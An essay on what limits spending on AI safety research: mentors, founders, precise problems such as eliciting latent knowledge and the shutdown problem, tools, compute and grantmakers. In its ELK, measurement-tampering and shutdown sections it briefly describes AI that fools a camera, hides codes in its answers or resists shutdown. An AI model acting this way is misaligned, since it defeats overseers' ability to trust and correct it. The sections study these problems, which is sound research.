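Some of a mentor's work requires no special knowledge of the subject, so someone else can help a junior researcher plan a project, keep it moving and notice when it has stalled. Every MATS fellow has a research manager as well as a mentor, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that a good research manager doesn't need to be a great researcher.

Research managers can increase how much money a direction can use now without making it grow faster. Suppose they let each of the five mentors take six juniors instead of three. If the juniors turn out as well as before, growth rises from 20% to 50% a year. If each junior gets half as much of the mentor's attention and is half as likely to become a mentor, growth stays at 20%. Even then, the direction employs 35 researchers instead of 20 and can spend $10.5 million a year, plus the managers' salaries.

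The doubling is probably too optimistic for theory, where a manager can see that a junior researcher has been stuck on a proof for a month but can't tell whether the proof is worth finishing. Good research managers are also hard to find because, as Kidd explains, employers want both people skills and research experience, and few candidates have both.

Managers at AI companies have much larger teams. According to Kidd, some people at OpenAI manage 10 to 20 others, and one person in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Such large teams can work because the companies choose people who will soon be able to lead research themselves. Kidd says hiring managers often tell him that they have money and a clear need, but that the candidates aren't good enough. A small direction that built equally large teams without access to the same candidates would have many juniors waiting for advice.

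### New organisations

Marius Hobbhahn made the best-known case that the real shortage is of employers. In 2023, soon after starting Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, he argued that existing organisations were growing too slowly to take on all the capable people who applied. He roughly estimated that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places. He based this on his own hiring round, conversations with other employers and the quality of the people he saw them reject, and admitted he had no solid method.

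Hobbhahn accepted that mentorship was a bottleneck but thought new organisations would help relieve it. He argued that many fairly junior people could already supervise others, especially if they had managed people elsewhere, and that some of the best potential mentors worked at large AI companies where they taught few newcomers. He also thought a new group didn't need a brilliant research agenda, because it could spend its first year repeating and extending other people's work while its members learned to lead.

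He also thought that little would be lost if a group failed. Most of its members would otherwise not be working on AI safety, and they could use their new knowledge elsewhere if the group closed. He suggested that funders offer each team of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 for a year.

The low end of Hobbhahn's estimate, a factor of 2, counts people who could contribute within a month of starting a job. They need an employer, and a new organisation is a good way to provide one. The high end, a factor of 20, counts people who could contribute within six months with decent mentorship. Most of that larger surplus can't be used without more mentors, so the high estimate is compatible with what the MATS interviewees said two years later.

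Hobbhahn said, for example, that he would have given at least $500,000 for a year to Jesse Hoogland's early work on singular learning theory, a small direction, although Hoogland was fairly junior by the usual standards. Hoogland, a MATS alumnus, went on to co-found the research group Timaeus, and Arb Research counts 10 to 50 people working on learning dynamics. So a direction can grow from people a cautious employer might not have put in charge. But this is one success, and groups that failed are harder to find.

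Kidd makes a similar argument in *AI safety undervalues founders*. Applications to MATS are growing more than 1.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers in the field is growing only 1.25-fold, and Kidd attributes much of the gap to a lack of founders and training programmes. He acknowledges a conflict of interest and says he has less evidence than he would like. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* looked for solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders and found none. MATS (2026) has nonetheless added a track for people who want to start organisations, and now runs three fellowships a year to take more people.

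The main objection is that founders need more judgment than employees and get less help. Another comment on *AI safety undervalues founders* points out that a founder constantly has to decide what to do next, with no mentor and often no clear sign when a decision was wrong. The commenter expects most attempts to start a mechanistic interpretability organisation to fail. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, is a large direction with plenty of published work, and a founder in a direction with three researchers would have even less to build on.

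Another critic in the same discussion worried that as the field grows, everyone in it becomes harder to assess, because people whom it attracts and then turns away have a reason to make themselves look better than they are. Kidd replied that MATS had felt little pressure of this kind from rejected applicants, and that its bar had risen with every programme. The critic thought it obvious that the typical fellow had got worse. They seem to have been judging fellows by different standards, since Kidd pointed to technical skill, mentors' ratings and jobs, while the critic cared about whether fellows understood why AI might be dangerous. For a small theoretical direction, neither would matter as much as whether a fellow could come up with a good new problem.

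In the model, a new organisation helps if it turns juniors into mentors sooner or gives people a reason to stay. But if two of five mentors stop teaching to raise money, rent an office and hire staff, only three are left to teach for a year or two. The safest founders for a small direction are probably people who have just finished training in it and would otherwise leave for lack of a job.

### When there are only two or three mentors

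If a field has 200 mentors and 10% leave each year, it loses about 20 and the rest keep teaching. A direction with two mentors usually loses nobody in a given year, but when one leaves, it loses half its teaching. If each of the two has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, there is a 7% chance that both will be gone within three years, before a junior who starts today has finished training. At 25% a year, that chance is 33%. These calculations assume that the two decide separately, but colleagues often leave together, so the real risk may be higher.

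When one mentor leaves, their juniors must find another supervisor in a direction that has only one left, change subject, or carry on alone. A funder can help by promising the juniors' salaries for longer than the mentor's, or by paying for two mentors to share each junior, though sharing takes time from both mentors.

The companies are well placed to attract these people. Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, while the whole field grew by about a quarter. At those rates, the team's share of the field would rise 2.4-fold in a year. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and over 35% of past cohorts then joined the company. Fellows also had a mentor and money for computing. A theory group with one supervisor and a two-year grant can't easily offer a young mathematician the same support or job prospects.

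When someone leaves a neglected direction for a company's safety team, the direction loses a mentor and can use less money than before. That person may do more good at the company, so a funder who cares about the whole field shouldn't count every such move as a waste.

Hiring within a direction can cause the same trouble on a smaller scale. Suppose a direction has two groups, one with two mentors and the other with one, and each mentor supervises three juniors. A generous grant lets the larger group hire the smaller one's only mentor. The larger group can tell its funder that it has grown by half, but the direction still has three mentors, and the smaller group's three juniors have nobody to supervise them.

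## How do unclear problems and missing tools keep newcomers out?

If a direction has neither clear problems nor the software to work on them, every newcomer has to learn it from the few people who already know it. Mentors then spend part of their time making up for what nobody has written down. A capable newcomer could begin without asking anyone if the problems and software were available.

### From a worry to a problem

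Most alignment directions begin as a worry, such as the fear that an AI system will know about a danger and not report it. Before a funder can pay newcomers to work on the problem, somebody has to define its terms, find a subproblem small enough for one person, and choose a test that shows whether an attempt has worked. A first result then gives others something to extend. The steps don't always come in that order, but the test matters most for a newcomer, because without one only the direction's founder can tell whether an attempt is any good.

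Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a well-documented example. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, set out the problem in December 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each plan it could carry out, and picks plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans fool the camera without protecting the diamond. To predict the video correctly, the AI must in some sense know which plans do this, and the problem is how to get it to tell us.

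Christiano and colleagues considered adding a "reporter", a second part of the AI that answers questions about what the first part knows. People could train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to check. But two different reporters would get all those cases right: one that translates the AI's knowledge into human terms, and one that answers with whatever a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when a plan fools people, and in those cases people can't supply the right answers for training.

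ARC also offered a subproblem, ontology identification, which is to translate between the AI's picture of the world and a human's when the two have little in common. For example, the AI might track what is at every point in space, while the human thinks about diamonds and robbers. ARC's test for solutions is a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a conceivable world, however unlikely, where that training would produce the wrong reporter. ARC wanted a proposal that nobody could break, and hoped by the end of 2022 to have made significant progress or at least to see clearly why the problem was hard.

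### What the ELK contest produced

*Prizes for ELK proposals* opened the role of builder to anyone. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 to $50,000 for any proposal that survived all the counterexamples published so far. Entrants only had to make ARC think of a new counterexample, not solve ELK. ARC said a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

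The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported 30 proposals from 25 people. By the end of the contest in February 2022, the center had received 197 proposals. It paid $274,000, about $1,400 per proposal, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

One popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with another task, since honest answers should be useful. ARC's breaker replied that a dishonest reporter could help just as much by hiding a code in the wording of its answers. Proposals that failed this way earned an honourable mention. Other entrants anticipated this and restricted the wording, or required the answers to be consistent with one another. ARC could still imagine a reporter that hid its code in facts nobody could check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, but only by making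 a further pessimistic assumption about the world. These entrants won prizes.

Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. Nobody won the $50,000 prize for an unfamiliar idea that was promising enough or took a new idea to refute. The contest looks much more successful as training than as a search for solutions, because many outsiders who started from a document caught up with ARC's own researchers within about two months. ARC helped by answering questions and commenting on outlines when it had time.

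The contest also drew attention to some of its entrants. Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, now works at Anthropic on getting models to tell the truth. Jacob Hilton, another first-round winner, is ARC's vice-president of research. Both might have entered the field without the contest.

Progress on ELK has been slow. After the contest, Mark Xu put the chance of a complete solution at about one in three. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then turned to a related problem, mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model produces a good-looking result for an unusual reason. ARC was less welcoming to outsiders this time, warning that its write-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, was "not a polished product intended to be understandable to many people".

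Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the field still lacked a precise framework, and they supplied a formal definition using diagrams of cause and effect. They proved that training with feedback only on an AI's behaviour can't guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. This is because, as ARC argued informally in 2021, an honest AI and one that predicts its evaluators' verdicts can behave identically throughout training. ARC had also guessed in 2022 that better data alone wouldn't solve ELK.

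So it took four and a half years to get from a clear informal statement of the problem to this theorem. The framework also assumes that every question is about a variable the AI can report on, which leaves out ontology identification, the part ARC found hardest. Anthropic still classifies ELK as a task on which humans struggle to supervise research, unlike deception and jailbreaks, which have public benchmarks.

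### Which problems can a newcomer start on?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now works on several problems, which are at very different stages. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is one ARC researcher's personal account of them.

| Problem | What a newcomer would find |
|---|---|
| Estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on samples | A separate problem for each type of network, which ARC can hand to academics |
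| Do the same for real-world inputs | Bounded technical questions that need too much background to hand out |
| Describe the structure that training puts into a network | Half-formed ideas, and no substantial example that ARC fully understands |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | A hope that nobody has turned into a mathematical conjecture |

Newcomers can work alone only on the first of these. The second also has clear questions, but they depend on background that ARC hasn't yet written up for outsiders. The researcher thinks ARC could do so with some work, which would be a fairly easy way to let more people in. ARC probably can't do the same for anomaly detection, because the researcher doubts that anyone there can explain how it would work.

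In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned the first problem into a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* asks for an algorithm that takes the weights of a random neural network and estimates the network's average output. AIcrowd, which hosts such competitions, automatically scores each entry by its error and how much computation it uses. Teams could submit up to 50 times a day in the first phase, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), whereas ELK entrants had to wait for ARC to read their proposals.

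Entrants also learned from one another. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) catalogued the methods that entrants had described in public, and five days later its author had fourteen more write-ups to add. By September the leading entries were far more accurate than the simple example methods supplied with the contest.

### The shutdown problem

The AI Alignment Awards ran two contests at once, which allows a rough comparison between a problem with theorems and one without. One contest, which Open Philanthropy supported with $75,000, was on the shutdown problem. The problem is how to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares and colleagues had already proved theorems about it in 2015. The other contest was on goal misgeneralization, in which an AI stays capable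 in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

The AI Alignment Awards told entrants they needed no experience in AI safety and could win up to $100,000. Its two contests drew 118 entries, seven of which won $5,000 to $16,000 each.

The largest prize went to Elliott Thornley, who proved two theorems more general than those from 2015. Under certain conditions, the more useful an agent is, the more often it will try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button. Thornley then went through the conditions one at a time, asking which an AI could safely violate. This is a good way for a newcomer to start, since a theorem's assumptions are a list of things to try changing.

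Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a proof short enough to illustrate here. Snyder considered two rules that an agent indifferent to shutdown might be expected to follow:

- If two actions make shutdown equally likely, it prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- If one action gives more utility than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, it prefers that action.

Both sound harmless, but consider four actions with made-up numbers.

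| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |

An agent that follows the first rule prefers A to B and C to D. If it also follows the second, it prefers B to C and D to A. These preferences are circular, so no agent with consistent preferences can follow both rules. Snyder didn't need a laboratory to show this, and anyone who proposes a solution to the shutdown problem can now check which rule their solution breaks.

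The three winning entries on goal misgeneralization were less precise: a framework for predicting which goals an AI learns, a sketch of a way to explain an agent's behaviour, and a theory of how human values fit together. John Wentworth, one of the judges, praised the first proposal's grasp of the issue but didn't find it particularly promising, and he saw little technical development in the third. This is weak evidence, since there were only seven winners and two of the four shutdown prizes went to work without theorems. But it fits the idea that newcomers do their best work on problems that someone has already made precise.

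### Why funders prefer existing directions

In early 2024 MATS interviewed 31 people in AI safety, including some who fund independent researchers. These funders thought there were plenty of talented applicants. They wanted more proposals on a few existing directions, such as those in Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals, and fewer speculative new agendas.

They had good reasons. Established directions had more experiments than people to run them. One of the people who wrote up the interviews guessed that each direction could take on more than 100 extra experimenters if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. People who can start a new agenda take years to develop and produce little along the way, so a grantmaker can't easily tell slow progress from none. A newcomer to an existing direction can also work on its problems and use its software from the first day.

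A direction that is still being defined needs funding to produce a clear problem and a test, so it can't offer them when it applies. Without funding it stays vague, and next year's proposal looks just as speculative. The interviews probably also understate the need for new agendas, because most small organisations exist to pursue their founder's idea and have little use for a second founder. One reader compared asking them about this need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

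The preference makes sense for most of the money, but not all of it. Paying two people for a year to write down a problem, a worked example and a test would cost about $600,000 at the $300,000 per researcher assumed earlier. A funder can judge the result partly by whether people outside the project start using it. Funders can also publish problems themselves, as Britain's Alignment Project did with its research agenda.

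### When a definition comes too early

A precise problem can attract people to the wrong work. When ARC announced the ELK results, Xu said ARC would probably keep looking for a method that works in every conceivable world until it found a fundamental reason why none could exist. One commenter called this a mistake that shut out the most promising approaches. Many different models can fit the same data, the commenter argued, so a solution has to assume some structure in the model, and someone looking for counterexamples can always imagine a model without that structure.

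Researchers may also drift towards a version of the problem that they can test. ELK is about questions whose answers people can't check, but an automatic test needs questions whose answers somebody knows, so any benchmark for ELK is at least partly a substitute for the real problem. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) covers the narrower task of telling whether an AI has interfered with several measurements of the same outcome. It explains that this is probably easier than eliciting arbitrary knowledge, because real successes and faked ones should leave different patterns across the measurements.

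Mallen and Belrose built another substitute in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, only on prompts without "Bob", and it could still recover the right answer when "Bob" appeared. But ELK is about output that people would find hard to evaluate, which their models generally couldn't produce.

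The Alignment Research Center (ARC) runs a contest with the same weakness, because it uses random networks and real AI systems aren't random. One entrant told ARC that trained networks would be much more motivating. ARC answers that it hopes to solve the random case first and then adapt the method to each step of training. That may well be right, and starting on an easier problem is better than not starting. But a funder who counts papers or contest entries could mistake progress on the easier problem for progress on the original one.

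### Tools

In 2021, a student who wanted to test an idea for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) on a real model would have had to train a model that gave false answers while representing the true ones internally, collect questions with known answers, and write code to read the model's internal activity. Mallen and Belrose released models, questions, and code for this in December 2023.

Others soon used them. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated their experiments four months later on recurrent neural networks, which have a different design from the original models. It also used a second interpretability tool from a public library, with light changes to the code. *MechELK* (2026) reused their benchmark, along with three open language models and public sparse autoencoders that someone else had already trained. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that split a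 model's activity into pieces that people can more easily interpret.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) avoided training a dishonest model by using Chinese models that already give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Some of these models occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. The researchers wrote 90 test questions with the help of other AI models, and for most of the study used models that fit on a single reasonably sized processor. They also downloaded versions that others had already modified to refuse less often, and released their own code and questions.

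Four of the six authors did this work during the MATS programme, and the other two were Sam Marks, the ELK prizewinner, and Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher. Good tools had left the four more time for research, but they still needed experienced colleagues.

These cases show that people reuse tools, but they don't show how many newcomers would have stayed away without them. Mechanistic interpretability has far more researchers than alignment theory. Tools attract researchers to a direction, but a direction with more researchers also builds more tools. Popular tools can also keep people working on an approach that others have moved away from. In a 2025 report listed by Arb Research, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described negative results with sparse autoencoders and gave the method lower priority. *MechELK* still built on sparse autoencoders in 2026, when ready-made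 ones were free to download.

Alignment theory needs different tools. A mathematician who wants to understand what training puts into a network would probably gain more from one fully worked example than from any software, but ARC doesn't have one. Once a problem is precise, though, programmers can help. For the estimation contest, AIcrowd provides a starter kit that lets entrants test a method on their own computers, and a library that counts every arithmetic operation, so that a faster machine gives no advantage. ARIA is also paying for a toolkit for its own programme. Nobody could write such software for anomaly detection, because the problem isn't defined precisely enough to say what the software should compute.

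### Computing power and access to models

Much of this work needs little computing power. AIcrowd runs contest entries on ordinary processors, and a proof needs even less. Costs rise when researchers study the most capable models or have AI systems do much of the research.

Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute are starting, wants to do both. It hopes to raise $100–150 million at first, and at least ten times as much if its automated research goes well, largely to pay for the use of AI models. It also expects AI companies to keep some of their best models private for long periods and share them only with groups that have invested heavily in security. People outside the company may also have a say in who gets access to some models.

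Security costs burden small groups most because much of the expense doesn't depend on how many people they employ. Suppose security costs $2 million a year. A group of three researchers who cost $300,000 each would see its budget more than triple, from $900,000 to $2.9 million. For a group of 60, the middle of the range that Resolution hopes to reach within two years, it would add only 11%. A larger grant can therefore earn a better return than a small one, because security takes up a smaller share of it.

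A funder could instead pay for one secure facility that several small groups share. Resolution would like to share its own systems with other organisations, but it isn't yet sure how that would fit with the companies' security requirements.

### What money fixes quickly

Money can close an engineering gap within months. AIcrowd opened the warm-up round of ARC's contest on 28 May 2026 and took final entries until 17 October, so outsiders got a problem, a scoring system and several rounds of competition in under five months. Buying ordinary computing power is even faster. Getting access to private models takes longer because the companies have to agree, even if a funder pays for the security.

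Definitions are much harder to buy. ARC's $274,000 brought in 197 proposals for ELK but no formal definition, and anomaly detection still doesn't have one years after ARC took it up. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Extra people don't help much at this stage, since most would need the definition before they could start. A funder can pay the two or three people who might find one to keep trying for longer, but they could use only a small part of $10 million a year.

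A more clearly defined problem also makes it easier to know when to stop. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who has come back to lead the organisation, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. ARC is now making a specific bet that evidence could refute, so he thinks that if the bet is wrong, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

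## What happens when few people can judge the work?

Even when a direction has mentors, clear problems and good tools, a funder still needs a grantmaker with time to handle the proposal and someone who can judge the research. Funders can hire more grantmakers, though slowly. Qualified judges are harder to find, because a direction with three researchers may have none except those three.

### Too few grantmakers

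Hazell estimated, in 20 minutes and with little confidence, that there are 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide. Including programme leaders and advisers raised the estimate to 70 to 90. If 30 to 60 people handle the $1.8 billion expected in 2026, each is responsible for an average of $30–60 million.

In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that he expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If he failed to hire a grantmaker, he wrote, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. He often hires recent graduates, but they need experienced managers, and his hiring rounds routinely end with fewer new staff than planned.

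Hazell worked on the same team until early 2026. He regularly saw it reject or delay proposals that were plausibly good enough, mostly because nobody had time to assess them. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says that other major funders also report giving less than they could because they lack staff. None of these sources is neutral, since Muehlhauser was recruiting, Hazell was about to join another funder, and Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder.

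Muehlhauser's team funds incoming proposals, renews old grants, and creates new grantees by spotting a gap, headhunting a founder and helping the project start. It has shifted towards creating grantees because it now expects powerful AI sooner and hasn't received good applications to fill many of the gaps. Creating grantees takes far more staff time per dollar, so the team closed its open call for proposals on AI governance. A similar choice in alignment would disadvantage small directions, because researchers unknown to grantmakers can answer an open call but won't be headhunted.

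The strongest dissent came from the commenter who thought five organisations (Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell) could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes on evaluators for a month or two, and they direct millions of dollars for simple reasons, such as a group seeming good and being short of money. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if it doesn't, SFF is doing harm and should stop.

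Muehlhauser gave four reasons for such gaps, and more grantmakers would remove only two of them: needs that nobody has rechecked, and the queue for assessment. He added that new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and on creating grantees, whereas SFF almost always responds to applications. By his account, he mainly lacks people who can start new projects, so unmet needs at five well-known groups are weak evidence against his view. Another reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which of the four reasons applied to each applicant. This would take little effort and help SFF a good deal.

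A different critic divided about 1,400 people in AI safety by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people each, or about three ten-person organisations, which doesn't sound like too much work. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that what matters is how many people would work on AI safety if funded. The critic wasn't convinced, and suggested that if money is plentiful and workers are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should do the work themselves. This argument is particularly strong in alignment theory, where anyone who can judge the research can probably also do it or teach it.

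Peter Favaloro gave a more mixed account before Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals in technical AI safety. He agreed that the organisation had made too few technical grants for a year or two because it lacked grantmakers, and that this shortage came partly from difficulty hiring technical ones. But the team was somewhat surprised by how few "excellent, shovel-ready" grants it found when it looked for opportunities it was missing.

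Both statements can be true, because a search for projects ready to fund would miss a promising one that still lacks a founder or a well-defined problem. Favaloro's team had already hired some junior grantmakers when Open Philanthropy published its call. Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2025 were more than three times the 2024 total. The increase suggests that too few staff and the lack of an open invitation had been holding back a good deal of spending, though it doesn't show that the extra grants were as good as the earlier ones.

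### What a reviewer's mistakes cost

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals of equal size, of which 10% are good. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time, on good and bad proposals alike, approves 80 of the 100 good ones and 180 of the 900 bad ones. Only 31% of the approved proposals are good, because the bad ones were nine times as common to begin with. In general, if a share p of proposals is good and the reviewer is right with probability a, the good share of the approved set is

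pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

Suppose also that a good proposal does five times as much good per dollar as the funding bar requires, and a bad one does no good.

| Reviewer's accuracy | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Share that is good | Return per dollar (bar = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 50 | 450 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 80 | 180 | 31% | 1.5 |
| 95% | 95 | 45 | 68% | 3.4 |

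The proposals are the same in every row, but funding them is an excellent use of money with the best reviewer and falls below the bar with a reviewer who guesses. The funder can't avoid this by spending less, since nobody knows which approved proposals are bad. In this example, the funder shouldn't make any grants unless the reviewer is right more than 69% of the time. Poor judgement has the same effect as a lower q in the earlier model, and it can make a promising direction look like a low-promise one.

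It also gives funders a good reason to prefer people they know. Suppose that 40% of proposals from well-known researchers are good. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time would then approve a set that is 73% good, which is better than the set a reviewer who is right 95% of the time would approve from the original pool. A funder with ordinary reviewers can therefore get more from each dollar by backing familiar names than by finding an outstanding expert to read proposals from strangers. Good researchers whom nobody knows still go without money, even if funders aren't prejudiced against them.

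The preference for work that is easy to show has a similar cause. Hazell points out that a grant that looks obviously good to someone who has spent months on a subject may not look that way to the chief executive who has to approve it. A grantmaker can convey a list of publications or a benchmark score more easily than a specialist's hunch about a half-finished theory. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, predicts that new donors with AI wealth will by default favour "legible, safe choices" and miss small or strange opportunities. His opinion is informed by assessing grants for SFF four times, though the essay promotes an alternative.

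A rejection by one funder can also put off the next. In the example, 20 good proposals and 720 bad ones remain after the 80% reviewer has chosen. A second funder with an equally accurate reviewer would approve 16 of the good ones and 144 of the bad ones, so only 10% of its grants would be good. This is why 80,000 Hours warns grantmakers about adverse selection, the tendency for the proposals still available to be those that others turned down for good reason. But a neglected direction may lack money because nobody has looked at it, in which case the lack of money isn't evidence about its quality. A newcomer to grantmaking can't easily tell whether a direction was rejected or overlooked, which is another reason for funders to share why they said no.

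### Why a small direction is hard to judge

Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) agent foundations work was unusually thorough. MIRI submitted five results it considered particularly noteworthy. Four technical advisers divided the detailed reviews of four papers among themselves, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven professors and a graduate student. It could find only one suitable outside reviewer for one of the papers. Staff member Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and staff and advisers then met for a whole day.

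Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its research agenda and that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might support. It thought MIRI's total output was about what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. But it called its view of the agenda's potential particularly tentative, since few people were clearly qualified to assess it. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, partly in case this view was wrong, and decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

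Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy thought he might understand the work better than the other advisers did. It asked for papers by newer MIRI staff partly because Christiano might have collaborated on some of the older ones. Funders of a small direction often have to choose between a reviewer who knows the work and one who has no connection with it.

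MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, their verdict was weak evidence about its progress, like that of the reviewer in the example who guesses. But a group that had made no progress could have made the same prediction. The paper that was hardest to find a reviewer for was also the one whose outside reviewer found it technically impressive.

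A year later, MIRI had written up its fifth result, logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. A highly regarded machine-learning researcher reviewed it very favourably. Largely because of that review, Open Philanthropy raised its support from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year, for a total of $3.75 million over three years. It had also become less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement. Most of its advisers' opinions were still unfavourable, but with so few people qualified to judge the work, one reviewer's opinion had a large effect on the funding.

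Few grants today could justify that much checking. A grantmaker who moves $30 million in a 2,000-hour year has one hour per $15,000, or about 33 hours for a $500,000 grant. Dewey alone spent three times that. At the same rate, smaller grants would get even less time. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, or about $37,000 each. Coefficient Giving's average AI safety grant is about 48 times as large, so the Long-Term Future Fund has to make about 48 decisions to move the same money.

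Grantmakers can't always settle a funding decision by asking experts. *More on Deferral* (Lawsen, 2026) describes decisions at Coefficient Giving with tens of millions of dollars at stake in which two of the world's top five or so experts gave contradictory answers. The grantmaker then has to follow the arguments, push back and form a view, which is much easier for someone who knows the subject. Lawsen was trying to hire people with technical backgrounds because the team had too few. He warns that a grantmaker without that depth risks tracking only the "legible social surface" of a field, such as who is well known and well connected.

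Conflicts of interest rule out some of the remaining judges. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) announces 42 grants from 654 applications and apologises to some applicants with great ideas, either because the evaluators couldn't look closely enough to feel comfortable or because they had complicated conflicts of interest. Other funders accept evaluators with such ties. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, both leaders of MIRI, among the fund's evaluators.

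Results come too slowly to show which reviewers are good. If a reviewer approved a project on eliciting latent knowledge in 2022, the funder might still not know today whether that was wise. The funder therefore can't tell a reviewer who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 55% of the time, though in the example only the first makes the grants worthwhile. The best reviewers are also likely to be the direction's mentors, so reviewing takes time they could spend with students.

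### Part-time evaluators and regranting

SFF relies on part-time evaluators called recommenders, one of whom describes the 2026 round in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). SFF told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work and asked them to spend one of those hours glancing at 150 to 200 applications, or about 20 seconds each. This recommender thinks they read no application in full, and complains that nobody follows an applicant from one year to the next. Even so, they guess that the grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money.

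SFF's operators replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and divided these among themselves. The expected 30 hours, spread over 50 applications, comes to 36 minutes each. Mowshowitz has consistently spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and already knew many of the applicants, but still felt short of time. Part-time evaluators can direct money to groups with a reputation, but they can't learn an unfamiliar theory in 36 minutes, so they help a small direction only if one of them already knows it.

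Regranting gives individuals their own budgets, which they can spend without waiting for a committee. SFF has about 40 such people, called speculators, who approved more than $8 million in grants in April and May 2026. Its main process, by contrast, takes five months from the application deadline to a decision. Regranting is probably the quickest remedy for a neglected direction, since a funder needs to find only one trustworthy person who understands the work.

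According to an applicant's account in *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* (2026), a speculator's early grant has another benefit because it signals to later evaluators that someone knowledgeable has already checked the project. But the signal is only as reliable as the speculator's judgment. If the later evaluators can't judge the work either, they may repeat the speculator's mistake, and six approvals would then provide no more information than one.

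### Pooled evaluation

Donors can also share evaluators. Habryka (2026) described a platform for this in *Lightcone Commons* in July and expected it to distribute $15–25 million in its first round. Each evaluator ranks the projects they would fund and says how much they would give each one before the next becomes a better use of money. Donors can rank projects in the same way, or rank the evaluators they trust. If one donor would fund a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000.

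The platform suits small directions better than SFF does because evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise. It also pays them 2% of the money that follows their advice. A specialist who steered $900,000 a year to a three-person direction would earn $18,000. Habryka says evaluators need at least 40–50 hours to start and 20–30 hours for each quarterly round, so the specialist would earn more than $100 an hour in the first year. If the direction deserved only a $50,000 trial grant, the specialist would earn $1,000, or less than $10 an hour. A specialist who recommended no funding would earn nothing from the direction, which is a poor incentive for honest judgement.

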